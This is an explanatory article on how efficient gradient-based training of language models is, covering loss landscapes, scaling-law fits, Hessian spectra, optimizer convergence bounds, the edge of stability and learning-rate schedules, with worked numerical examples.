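# How inefficient is gradient-based training? What loss landscapes show, and how much room remains for better algorithms

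## What training does, and four ways to measure its efficiency

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training searches for good values by starting from random ones and changing them all slightly, often hundreds of thousands of times, each time in a direction that should lower a measured error. The largest training runs occupy whole data centers for months. How much of that work is necessary is an open question, and the answer depends on which resource one measures and what one compares it with.

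### One training step

The measured error is called the loss. For a language model, it is the average surprise at the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the surprise is −ln p nats. The surprise is 1.39 nats when p is 1/4 and zero when p is 1.

The settings in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, make a step concrete. Each step began with a batch of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, about half a million tokens in all. In the forward pass the network processes the passages and, at every position, assigns a probability to each of some 50,000 possible next tokens. The actual next tokens then fix the loss for the batch. In the backward pass the computer applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input, and so finds for every parameter how much the loss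 would rise if that parameter rose a little. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Last comes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes. The plainest such rule is gradient descent:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter at 0.500 with a slope of 2 moves to 0.480. Every other parameter moves by the same rule in the same step, and training continues with the next batch. Kaplan and colleagues repeated this 250,000 times for most of their models, using Adam, an optimizer that also rescales each slope by its recent size.

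The learning rate has to be small because the gradient gives the slope of the loss only near the current parameters. A large step can move the parameters to where the slope is different and raise the loss. The gradient is also noisy, because it is computed on a sampled batch and only estimates the gradient over all the text.

### The landscape, and the trouble with pictures of it

Every setting of the parameters has a loss. If we treat that loss as a height over a space with one dimension per parameter, we get a surface called the loss landscape, and training moves downhill on it. Curvature is how fast the slope changes in each direction. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, called the condition number, governs how slowly plain gradient descent moves.

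The familiar images of valleys and craters can mislead because they show only two dimensions of the loss landscape. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) draw them by starting from a trained network, picking two random directions in parameter space, and plotting the loss as they move the parameters along both. For a model with 70 billion parameters, and so 70 billion dimensions, those two directions will almost certainly miss the path that training took. The expected overlap between two random directions in n dimensions (the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them) is roughly √(2/(πn)), or about three parts in a million for this model.

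The scale of the weights can also make these plots misleading. In many common networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the plot. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier with small batches and again with large ones. Without weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks the weights, the small-batch solution sat in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. With weight decay, the widths swapped, but the small-batch network did better on new images both times. To correct for scale, they adjust the random directions to match the size of the network's weights before plotting.

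Even then, the plot's curvatures are weighted averages of the full surface's curvatures. If the plot bends downward, the full surface must also curve downward in some direction, but a smooth bowl only means that upward curvature dominates. The problem is worst at saddle points, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) shows that random projections generally misrepresent them. Li and colleagues checked some of their bowls by computing the extreme curvatures directly, and for one network the downward curvatures stayed below 1% of the upward ones over a large region. Such a picture can be roughly right, but confirming that requires this kind of direct check.

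### Counting the arithmetic, and predicting the loss

A standard estimate gives the arithmetic in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four more operations per parameter, so C ≈ 6ND. This estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the passages. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a fuller count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate. The paper's large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so by this estimate its training took about 5.9 ×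 10²³ operations.

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the final losses. Researchers call a fit of this sort a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of training removes this part.
- A/N^a is the penalty for a finite model: what a network of N parameters would still lose after perfect training.
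- B/D^b is the penalty for finite training, that is, for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

A, B and the exponents a and b are fitted constants. The published values were inaccurate, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With Chinchilla's size and data, these constants give a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97 nats.

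The last of those numbers, the 0.075 nats from B/D^b, includes any loss caused by waste in the training procedure. Even a small reduction in it takes much more text. Doubling Chinchilla's training text to 2.8 trillion tokens would remove only 0.017 nats. An algorithm that achieved the same reduction without the extra text would save half the tokens. The formula does not separate the effect of a poor optimizer from that of a shortage of text, because in a run that goes through its text about once, fewer tokens also means fewer steps, and B/D^b includes the effects of both.

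For a fixed training compute budget, the corrected fit gives the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often deliberately go far above this ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

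### Steps, tokens, operations, hours

Training efficiency can be measured by the number of steps, tokens, operations or hours that training takes. Steps happen in sequence because each one starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Tokens are the units of text the model trains on. Operations are the arithmetic calculations, and they largely determine the bill for chips and electricity. Hours are the elapsed time, which depends on the other three measures and on how many chips can share the work of a single step.

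Take an invented model with 1 billion parameters, and suppose that all three methods below reach the same loss on the same chips.

| Method | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens | Operations | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 1 million | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 100 |
| Doubled batch | 50,000 | 2 million | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 100 |
| Costlier step | 50,000 | 1 million | 50 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 100 |

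Doubling the batch halves the number of steps but doubles the work in each, so it saves no text or arithmetic. It can save time if the developer uses twice as many chips and splits the larger batch between them; in the ideal case, the run then takes 50 hours. The step with twice the arithmetic represents an optimizer that does more computation to get more out of each batch. Such an optimizer helps developers who are short of text, but not those who are short of chips.

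In real runs, increasing the batch size does not reduce the number of steps proportionally. Kaplan and colleagues distinguish the fewest steps needed to reach a given loss, which requires very large batches, from the least compute needed, which requires very small ones. The critical batch size is a rough compromise between the two. Beyond it, adding text to each batch saves few further steps.

Whole methods are usually compared by their compute multiplier. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei gives the example of a 2x multiplier, which lets a developer get for $5 million a coding score that used to cost $10 million. He says multipliers of about 1.2x are common, 2x occasional and 10x rare. He also counts gains from better hardware. A narrower definition is more useful for judging algorithms. It divides the number of operations the old method needs to reach a given loss or score by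 the number the new one needs. By this definition, both alternatives in the table have a compute multiplier of exactly 1, although they halve the steps. OpenAI similarly defined algorithmic efficiency, in an early analysis of progress in image recognition, as a reduction in the compute needed for a fixed capability, and treated dollar cost, the amount of data and training speed as separate measures.

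### Inefficient compared with what?

The most demanding comparison is with a proven limit on how fast the penalty for finite training can shrink, in general, for methods that use only noisy gradients. Hoffmann and colleagues take that limit to be 1/√D, where D is the number of training tokens, which is an exponent of one half. They describe their fitted exponent of 0.28 as far from this bound and call for future training methods to raise it. The size of the gap depends heavily on the fit. Halving the penalty takes 4 times the tokens at an exponent of one half and about 11 times at their unrounded value of 0.285, but only 6.7 times at the corrected 0.366. The bound also describes the worst case over broad classes of problems, so it doesn't show that some algorithm can reach that rate on text, or that none can beat it.

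An idealized algorithm that needs too much computation for ordinary use provides a more concrete standard. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) built an optimizer that corrects for curvature far more completely than practical ones do. With very large batches, it reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, against 292 for SOAP, a strong practical optimizer. This 5.4-fold reduction is in steps, not total compute, because each step requires much more computation. The models tested had at most 150 million parameters.

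Another way to measure efficiency is to compare a standard algorithm with better practical ones. Some of Adam's successors beat it in direct tests, and one of them, Shampoo, won a public benchmark by a margin of 28%, as Abreu and colleagues report. This is the safest evidence of waste, since existing algorithms already avoid it. But we can't infer much from it about how much waste is left, because the next algorithm may be much better or only slightly better.

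The fourth standard is the human brain, where the gap is widest. *Headroom for AI development*, an undated essay written with help from Dylan Foster and Alex Lamb, estimates that a child needs about 0.01% as much language as typically goes into a large language model. This estimate compares only the number of tokens. As far as anyone knows, the brain does not learn by the procedure described above, so the gap could persist even if gradient-based training were as good as it can be.

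These comparisons lead to a general claim that today's training uses far more steps, text or arithmetic than the task requires, and that better algorithms could reduce that use by a large factor, perhaps several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The claim doesn't come from any single author. Hoffmann and colleagues ask for a better exponent, Abreu and colleagues measure a gap in steps, and *Headroom for AI development* argues from children and animals. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

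The main opposing view is that progress comes mostly from scale and little from clever design. In the best-known evidence for it, Kaplan and colleagues found that performance depends strongly on parameters, data and compute, and only weakly on the shape of the network. One shallow, wide model came within 3% of the loss of a much deeper one. However, that experiment varied the architecture and kept the training algorithm mostly the same. A 3% difference is also less trivial than it sounds, because in their fit loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.050, so lowering it by 3% through scale alone takes about 1.8 times the compute.

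## Uneven curvature and the speed of gradient descent

Gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same learning rate. When the loss curves sharply in some directions and gently in others, no single learning rate suits them all, and training takes many small steps along the gentle ones. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, a short calculation gives the number of steps lost this way. The loss is much harder to measure in real networks, where the meaning of flat directions is also unclear.

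### The Hessian and the condition number

Moving one parameter of a network can change the loss's slope along all the others, so describing the curvature takes a table of numbers, called the Hessian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes, so a model with n parameters has a Hessian with n² entries.

The table always has n perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, for which moving along one changes the slope only in that direction. The rate at which the slope changes along an eigenvector is its eigenvalue. The surface bends upward where the eigenvalue is positive and downward where it is negative. The list of all n eigenvalues is the spectrum, and the largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the largest divided by the smallest is the condition number, κ.

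### A bowl with two parameters

Take a loss with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other:

L = ½(100x² + y²)

The minimum is at x = 0, y = 0. Suppose training starts at x = 1, y = 1. The slopes are 100x and y, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new x = (1 − 100η) × x

new y = (1 − η) × y

The steep direction limits the learning rate. At η = 0.021, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so the parameter jumps across the valley and lands farther from the minimum each time, and the loss grows without bound. Training is stable only if η is below 0.02. For any bowl, this limit is 2 divided by the sharpness.

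That limit makes progress slow in the flat direction. At η = 0.01, a single step takes x to exactly zero and the loss drops from 50.5 to 0.49. But y shrinks by only 1% per step, so it takes about 458 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) describes an almost immediate drop followed by a long, slow decline as typical of gradient descent on badly scaled problems.

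The best learning rate, 2/(100 + 1) or about 0.0198, makes both errors shrink equally fast. Each step leaves 99/101, or 98.0%, of the error, so reducing it 100-fold takes ln 100 / ln(101/99), or about 230, steps. The error here is the distance from the minimum, and the loss scales with the square of this distance, so the loss falls 10,000-fold in the same number of steps.

Momentum speeds this up with almost no extra computation. The optimizer keeps a running total of past gradients. At each step it multiplies the total by a number β below 1, adds the new gradient, and subtracts the learning rate times the total from the parameters. In the flat direction, successive slopes have the same sign, so the total builds up. In the steep direction, they tend to alternate in sign and cancel. With the best settings for this bowl, η = 0.033 and β = 0.67, each step leaves 9/11 of the error in the long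 run. At that rate, a 100-fold reduction takes about 23 steps.

That figure is slightly optimistic, because the formula describes only the long-run rate. Starting from rest with these settings, momentum first overshoots in the steep direction, and the distance from the minimum takes 44 steps to fall 100-fold, which is still about a fifth of the steps gradient descent needs.

Newton's method uses the Hessian itself. It divides the slope along each eigenvector by the curvature there:

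new parameters = old parameters − (inverse of the Hessian) × gradient

In the bowl, this subtracts 100x/100 from x and y/1 from y, and both reach zero in one step.

| Method | Share of the error left by each step | For κ = 100 | Steps for a 100-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) | 0.980 | about 230 |
| Momentum | (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) | 0.818 | about 23 |
| Newton | 0 | 0 | 1 |

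When the condition number κ is large, gradient descent needs about (κ/2) × ln R steps to reduce the error by a factor of R, and momentum needs about (√κ/2) × ln R. If κ is one million, a 100-fold reduction takes gradient descent about 2.3 million steps and momentum about 2,300. Newton's method still takes one step, but the Hessian of a model with 1 billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store and invert. The method also fails where curvature is negative, because dividing by a negative number reverses the step and moves the parameters uphill.

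### The limit for methods that use only gradients

Momentum replaces κ with its square root, and it is natural to ask whether a cleverer rule could get to the cube root. In general it can't. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin, in a book that appeared in English in 1983, asked how many gradients any method must compute on the worst loss of a given class. For smooth convex losses with condition number κ, and with more parameters than steps, the answer is of the order of √κ × ln R. Yurii Nesterov later gave the bound an explicit form. After k steps, on the worst such loss with a very large number of parameters,

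remaining error ≥ ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))^k × starting error

Momentum with the best tuning achieves this rate. Nesterov also covered convex losses whose smallest curvature may be zero, which would make κ infinite. For these losses, the excess loss after k steps can be as high as a constant times sharpness × (starting distance)² / (k + 1)², so no method can guarantee a decline faster than 1/k².

Goh proves the bound with a loss that links the parameters in a chain. The parameters all start at zero, and each one's slope depends only on its own value and those of its neighbors. The first gradient is nonzero only for the first parameter, so the first step moves only that one. Each later step can reach one more parameter along the chain. After k steps, every parameter beyond the k-th is still at zero and still has its initial error. The proof allows a separate learning rate for each parameter at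 each step, so it covers Adam as well as momentum.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. The loss must be convex, which rules out saddle points and separate valleys, and the gradients must be exact. The bound also describes the worst loss in the class, which can be far harder to minimize than the one at hand. For example, the two-parameter bowl can be minimized faster than the bound suggests. The conjugate gradient method, which also uses only gradients, finds the minimum of any such bowl in two steps. On larger bowls, it needs only as many steps as there are distinct eigenvalues.

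The loss in network training is not convex. Allowing non-convex losses can only make the worst case worse, but a language model's loss is one particular function and may be much easier than the worst case. The gradients are also noisy estimates, and Goh notes that once the noise outweighs the gradient, momentum is less effective and compounds the errors. An algorithm may also use more than gradients, including the curvature itself or knowledge of how the network is built. The bound still leaves room for rewriting the problem to make its condition number smaller. This is the purpose of a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient to offset uneven curvature.

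### Does a language model's loss behave like a bowl?

The calculations above apply to training only if the loss surface near the current parameters looks like a bowl. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and saved it after every tenth of the run. From each saved copy, they trained for another tenth of the run on a bowl fitted to the loss at that point, instead of on the real loss. (They built the bowl from the Gauss-Newton matrix, a part of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues.) They then measured the real loss at the resulting parameters.

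The bowl is a fair local description of the loss late in training but a poor one early on, when the loss falls fastest. With batches of 64 passages, bowls fitted in the first 60% of the run predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the run. A bowl fitted at the 80% mark stayed that accurate for 5.2% of the run, and one fitted at the 90% mark for 8.4%.

The limit on the learning rate affects even the early part of training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Because Adam rescales the slopes, the limit becomes 2 divided by the sharpness of the rescaled loss. Developers normally raise the learning rate slowly during a warmup period at the start of a run. Zhou and colleagues cut the warmup to 16 steps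 and tried five peak learning rates. The loss consistently spiked and stalled near the end of the warmup, with higher spikes at higher learning rates. The researchers attribute this to sharpness, which is very high at the start of training but soon falls.

### Measuring a matrix that is too big to store

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector is cheap, even when the Hessian itself would not fit on any computer, and these products are enough to recover much of the spectrum. The trick is to compute the gradient at two nearby points. In the bowl, move x from 1 to 1.01 and its slope becomes 101. Move it to 0.99 and the slope becomes 99. The difference, 2, divided by the distance of 0.02 between the points, is 100, which is the curvature in that direction. The same recipe works for any direction v in a network of any size:

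Hessian × v ≈ [gradient at (θ + εv) − gradient at (θ − εv)] / 2ε

Here θ is the current parameters and ε is a small number. Granziol and Juarev (2026) use this formula in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* and report that it takes two gradient computations plus a little arithmetic. Barak Pearlmutter published an exact version in 1994, which differentiates twice.

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian finds the direction with the largest curvature. Each product multiplies the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so after three products in the bowl, the steep component has grown a million times more than the flat one. The Lanczos algorithm gets more information from the same products. Starting from a random vector, it uses m products to compute m approximate eigenvalues and a weight for each, which estimates the fraction of directions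 with curvature near that value.

Finding small eigenvalues takes many matrix-vector products. Meterez and colleagues computed 1,200 products for each spectrum, using 10 million tokens per product, and could resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. The stored vectors filled about 750 gigabytes across 16 high-end chips. If each product takes about as much arithmetic as two gradient computations, one spectrum takes as much as training on 24 billion tokens, eight times as many as the model was trained on.

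### What the spectra look like

Levent Sagun and colleagues computed full spectra for small networks in 2016 and 2017 and found a few large eigenvalues and a vast bulk near zero. In 2019, Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues used the Lanczos algorithm to extend these measurements to much larger image classifiers. Meterez and colleagues recount that several papers from that period found roughly as many large outliers as image classes. Arjevani's *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the bulk and outliers as a persistent pattern.

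Language models also have uneven curvature. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) tested a tiny GPT trained to shift each letter of Shakespeare's text one place along the alphabet, a task simple enough to allow an analysis of the full Hessian. The largest eigenvalue was about 217, and most of the others were close to zero. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) measured the curvature of a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made from Meta's Llama. On a sample of news text, the algorithm assigned practically all the weight, meaning the estimated share of directions, to an eigenvalue of about 0.000001, while the largest eigenvalue was about 24,000. The outliers together had a weight on the order of one ten-billionth, which would be somewhere between a handful and a few dozen of the 70 billion directions.

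This picture is rough because Granziol used a single random starting vector and at most ten products, which yield only ten values, so one spike near zero represents billions of different eigenvalues. With 1,200 products, the spike becomes a slope. When training used small or medium batches, Meterez and colleagues found about as many large eigenvalues as there are tokens in the model's vocabulary (8,192), which fits the older finding if each possible next token counts as a class. The eigenvectors for these large eigenvalues lie mostly in the unembedding layer, the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token. Below this group, the eigenvalues decline gradually, roughly as a power law, as far down as the method could resolve.

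Many of the measured eigenvalues are negative, and some are very large in magnitude. On a sample of Wikipedia text, Granziol's 70-billion-parameter model had one of about −82,000, nearly four times the size of the largest positive one. Taken at face value, this means the finished model's loss could still fall steeply in some direction. Granziol and Juarev also found very large negative values in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, but they used only ten products and short passages, did not know what text the model had trained on, and call the result only indicative. The results depend heavily on the choice of text. For Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model with public training data, Granziol found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared on a larger sample of that data but persisted on text from another source.

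Small samples also produce spurious negative curvature. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) compares ten batches at one point in a run, with the loss rescaled as Adam would rescale it. The direction of largest upward curvature was nearly the same in all ten, but the direction of largest downward curvature was almost completely different each time, so it mostly reflected the particular batch. The enormous negative values in the largest models are therefore weak evidence of missed opportunities to reduce the loss. Some negative curvature is real, though. Meterez and colleagues found plenty of it using 10 million tokens, and using ten times more text did not significantly change the spectrum.

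Because some eigenvalues are negative or near zero, a network has no condition number in the strict sense. Researchers instead quote the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest one they could resolve, and this ratio is at least a million for the 150-million-parameter model.

### Curvature differs between the blocks of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on sampled batches, does much worse than Adam on transformers but about as well on convolutional networks, a standard design for images. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) link this long-standing puzzle to their finding that the Hessian's spectrum differs widely across a transformer's blocks of parameters, such as the separate matrices of its layers.

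Giving each block its own learning rate can save many steps. Suppose one block has curvatures 100 and 50 and another has curvatures 2 and 1. The whole problem has a condition number of 100, so gradient descent again needs about 230 steps to reduce the error 100-fold. But the condition number within each block is only 2. With a separate learning rate for each block, each step would cut the error to a third, and five steps would be enough for the same reduction. Adam comes close to this because it divides each slope by its recent size, and slopes are larger in the high-curvature block.

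*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) proves that, for bowl-shaped losses and up to logarithmic factors, Adam's step count grows with the condition number of the worst block of the Hessian, while gradient descent's grows with that of the whole Hessian. Consistent with this, SGD matched Adam in experiments where the blocks had similar spectra, as in convolutional networks, and fell behind where the spectra differed.

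The argument applies most directly when the blocks curve independently, meaning that moving the parameters in one block doesn't change the slopes in the others. Granziol and Juarev tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, treating each of its 28 layers as a block. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then repeated the calculation without the entries that link different layers. The relative error was 0.94 and the cosine similarity between the two results was 0.31. Independent layers would give 0 and 1, while a matrix with no block structure, whose entries have the same typical size everywhere, would give about 0.98 and 0.19. The layers in this model are therefore strongly coupled. The finding that layers' spectra differ still holds, but the coupling makes the proof a less precise guide to how much Adam gains.

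### Do the flat directions matter?

A huge condition number does not prove that training wastes steps, because moving along a flat direction may not lower the loss. Some directions are exactly flat, such as the one that scales up one layer's weights while scaling down the next layer's. The curvature along such a path is zero, which makes the condition number infinite, but no optimizer could lower the loss by moving along it. Arjevani attributes much of the bulk to a less visible symmetry. On this account, a trained network lies close to a highly symmetric configuration whose Hessian has many eigenvalues of exactly zero, and breaking the symmetry shifts them slightly.

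Nearly flat directions can be just as unimportant. If we add a third parameter to the bowl, with a curvature of one millionth and a starting error of 1, the condition number rises from 100 to 100 million, and gradient descent needs about 230 million steps to shrink every error 100-fold. But the new parameter adds only 0.0000005 to the loss, so the extra steps would barely reduce it.

What counts is how much loss a direction holds. In a bowl, that is

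excess loss = ½ × curvature × (distance from the minimum)² = slope² / (2 × curvature)

If a direction has a curvature of one millionth and its minimum is 1,000 units away, moving to that minimum lowers the loss by 0.5. Small reductions along a billion directions can also add up to a large one. Granziol makes a related point about his own spectra. He writes that "quite flat and flat are very different", and he could not distinguish them in his measurements.

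Meterez and colleagues estimated the excess loss in each direction for their model at the end of training, with Adam's rescaling included, and ranked the directions from largest eigenvalue to smallest. In the part of the tail they could resolve, the excess loss per direction fell slowly with rank, following a power law with an exponent of −0.1 to −0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and −0.3 to −0.6 for the Hessian. If an exponent of −0.2 held across the whole spectrum, the flattest 90% of directions would account for 84% of the excess loss. With an exponent of −0.5, they would account for 68%. This is the best evidence so far that the flat directions of a language model matter as a group, even though hardly any of them matters individually.

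Both percentages, however, extend a trend well past the range of the measurements, and they depend on the loss keeping its bowl shape all the way to the minimum, which may be very far away in a flat direction. A method that moved quickly along every flat direction would also amplify the noise in the gradient there along with the signal. In Goh's example of fitting a curve to data, the directions with the smallest eigenvalues are the most sensitive to errors in the data, and stopping before gradient descent has finished with them often gives better predictions.

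## Where the motion goes during a training run

Most of the remaining reduction in loss may come from moving along the flat directions of a language model's loss landscape, but most of an optimizer's motion can be along the steep ones, where it goes back and forth with little net effect. Whether that motion is wasted depends on how the rest of the run would go without it.

### The straight line from start to finish

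Researchers initially worried that training is slow because the loss landscape is full of obstacles, such as local minima (dips with higher ground all around). Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe looked for these obstacles in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014). They trained seven models, including image classifiers and a small language model, and computed the loss along the straight line from each model's random starting parameters to its trained ones. In most cases the loss fell smoothly all the way. The line for a convolutional network had one low, wide barrier near the start. The line for another model crossed a poor local minimum, but the path taken in training had stayed well away from it.

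If the right direction were known at the start, one coarse search along that line would nearly train the network, but finding the direction took a whole training run. A smooth loss along the line is also weak evidence about how many steps training needs. In a bowl-shaped loss, the loss falls smoothly along every straight line to the minimum, yet gradient descent is very slow when the condition number is high. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that uneven curvature and gradient noise were the main difficulties, and they warned that they had tested only networks already known to train well.

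Later work found limits to this result. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle repeated the test on more modern image classifiers and found that the loss stayed high along most of the line, falling only near the trained parameters. He also found that, soon after training began, barriers of higher loss lay on the straight line between the network's current parameters and its final ones. In 2021, James Lucas and colleagues showed that they could make the loss rise along the original line by encouraging the weights to move far from their starting values. So the line is not a shortcut for larger networks, though none of this shows that obstacles make training slow.

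### The edge of stability

Gradient descent on a bowl becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training runs often reach this limit. They computed every gradient on the full training set, which removes the sampling noise. The sharpness rose to the limit and then hovered there, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods.

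An invented loss with three parameters shows how this can happen:

L = ½sx² − 0.01s − z

Here x represents the position across a valley, s the steepness of its walls, and z the position along its floor. The sharpness is very close to s. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100.

1. While s is below 100, x shrinks toward zero. The slope along s is then about −0.01, so gradient descent slowly raises s and the valley gets steeper.
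2. When s reaches 101, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.02 × 101, or −1.02. The parameters jump from one wall to the other and land 2% farther out each time.
3. The slope along s is ½x² − 0.01. Once x is more than about 0.14 from the center, this slope is positive and gradient descent lowers s.
4. When s falls below 100, the jumps shrink and the cycle starts again.

Throughout the cycle, z grows by 0.02 per step, which lowers the loss by the same amount. In a bowl with fixed curvature, crossing the limit would make the loss grow without bound, but here the oscillation reduces the sharpness that caused it.

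Very little of the motion in this example is progress. For s to return to its starting value, x² must average 0.02 over a full cycle, so the typical jump across the valley is about 0.28, or 14 times as long as the step along the floor. The oscillation also raises the loss by an average of 1.

In 2025, Cohen and colleagues followed up with *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, which describes the path that remains when we average the oscillation away. For gradient descent with one unstable direction, this central flow moves downhill on

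loss + ½ × (mean squared oscillation) × sharpness

The oscillation is just large enough to keep the sharpness at the limit. In the three-parameter example, its size is 0.02, so the second term adds 0.01s, which cancels the −0.01s in the loss. The average path therefore holds s at 100 and moves steadily along z. Cohen and colleagues found that such flows accurately predicted the long-term course of training in real networks. The loss can therefore rise temporarily at the edge of stability while the average path continues to make steady progress.

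These results are for gradients without sampling noise. With small batches, noise causes oscillation too, and the sharpness typically settles below the limit.

### The steep directions dominate the gradient

In 2018, Guy Gur-Ari and colleagues reported that after a short initial period of training, the gradient lay mostly in the few directions with the largest curvature. There were about as many of these directions as classes in the data, so a ten-class image classifier with millions of parameters would have about ten. The directions also stayed mostly the same for long stretches of training. If learning took place in them, an optimizer could perhaps ignore all the others and train the model with much less computation.

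Minhak Song and colleagues tested this directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024). When they kept only the part of each update that lay in the steep directions, the loss stopped falling, though Wen, Li and colleagues describe the result as a slowdown in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024). When Song and colleagues instead removed the steep part, training worked about as well as before, even though they had discarded most of each update.

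The three-parameter valley behaves the same way. The slope across it is typically about 14 and the slope along the floor is 1, so the steep direction accounts for more than 99% of the gradient's squared length. But successive steps across the valley nearly cancel, while those along the floor add up. A large gradient component means that the loss is locally steep in that direction, but the parameters may still make little net progress along it.

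A direction that is steep at some point in training can still contribute to lasting progress. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) collected high-curvature directions from many points in a run and estimated how much movement along each one changed the loss on individual examples. They dropped the directions along which the average loss had risen between the first and last checkpoints, reasoning that these mostly reflected oscillation. Movement along the remaining directions reflected recognizable learning. In a model trained to add three-digit numbers, one set of examples improved together when the model learned to carry a digit, a change that the ordinary loss curves did not reveal.

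Song's result also doesn't directly estimate wasted compute. Removing the steep part of an update didn't make the rest any larger, so the network learned at about the same speed. To save steps, an optimizer would have to move faster along the flat directions without becoming unstable in the steep ones.

### The river valley and the falling learning rate

Wen and colleagues combined these observations in a proposed picture of language model training, in which the loss surface is a deep valley with a river winding along the bottom. Everywhere on the river, the gradient lies along the flattest direction, and all the other directions lead up the hillsides. One part of the loss depends on how far downstream the parameters are, and the other on how far up the hillside they are.

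The picture explains a common but odd-looking loss curve. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, developers raise the learning rate at the start, hold it constant for most of the run and cut it quickly at the end. During the constant phase, the loss is higher than with a schedule that lowers the learning rate gradually. It then falls sharply during the final cut and often finishes lower.

A long constant phase can look unproductive and still be worthwhile, as a small calculation shows. The calculation uses a valley with curvature 10 across it and a downhill slope of 0.1 along the river. At each step, the slope across the valley also has random noise with a variance of 40. Loss is measured relative to its value at the starting point on the river.

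| After 500 steps | Change from moving downstream | Added by bouncing | Net change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.01 | −0.050 | +0.105 | +0.055 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | −0.005 | +0.010 | +0.005 |

The run with the smaller learning rate looks better, although it has gone only a tenth as far. Lowering the first run's learning rate to 0.001 for another 200 steps reduces the bouncing, and the net change in its loss goes from +0.055 to −0.040. The other run is at +0.003 after the same 700 steps. Nearly all of the first run's 0.095 drop comes from the reduced bouncing, which had been hiding its progress downstream.

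Wen and colleagues found signs of this shape in real models. Along the straight line between two checkpoints from the constant phase, the loss had a single dip, as it would between opposite hillsides, while between two checkpoints from the decay phase the loss fell smoothly. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) also includes landscape plots that support this picture. The drop in loss when the learning rate decays is weaker evidence on its own, because lowering the learning rate reduces the loss in any noisy bowl, with or without a river.

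Wen and colleagues attribute this valley shape in text to differences in how predictable tokens are. If there are only two possible next tokens and the model gives one of them probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's score for that token is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Uncertain choices therefore create steep hillsides, while nearly certain ones, such as many facts, create flat directions. In a toy model that predicted each token from the one before it, the constant phase mainly learned the predictable tokens and the decay phase improved the uncertain ones.

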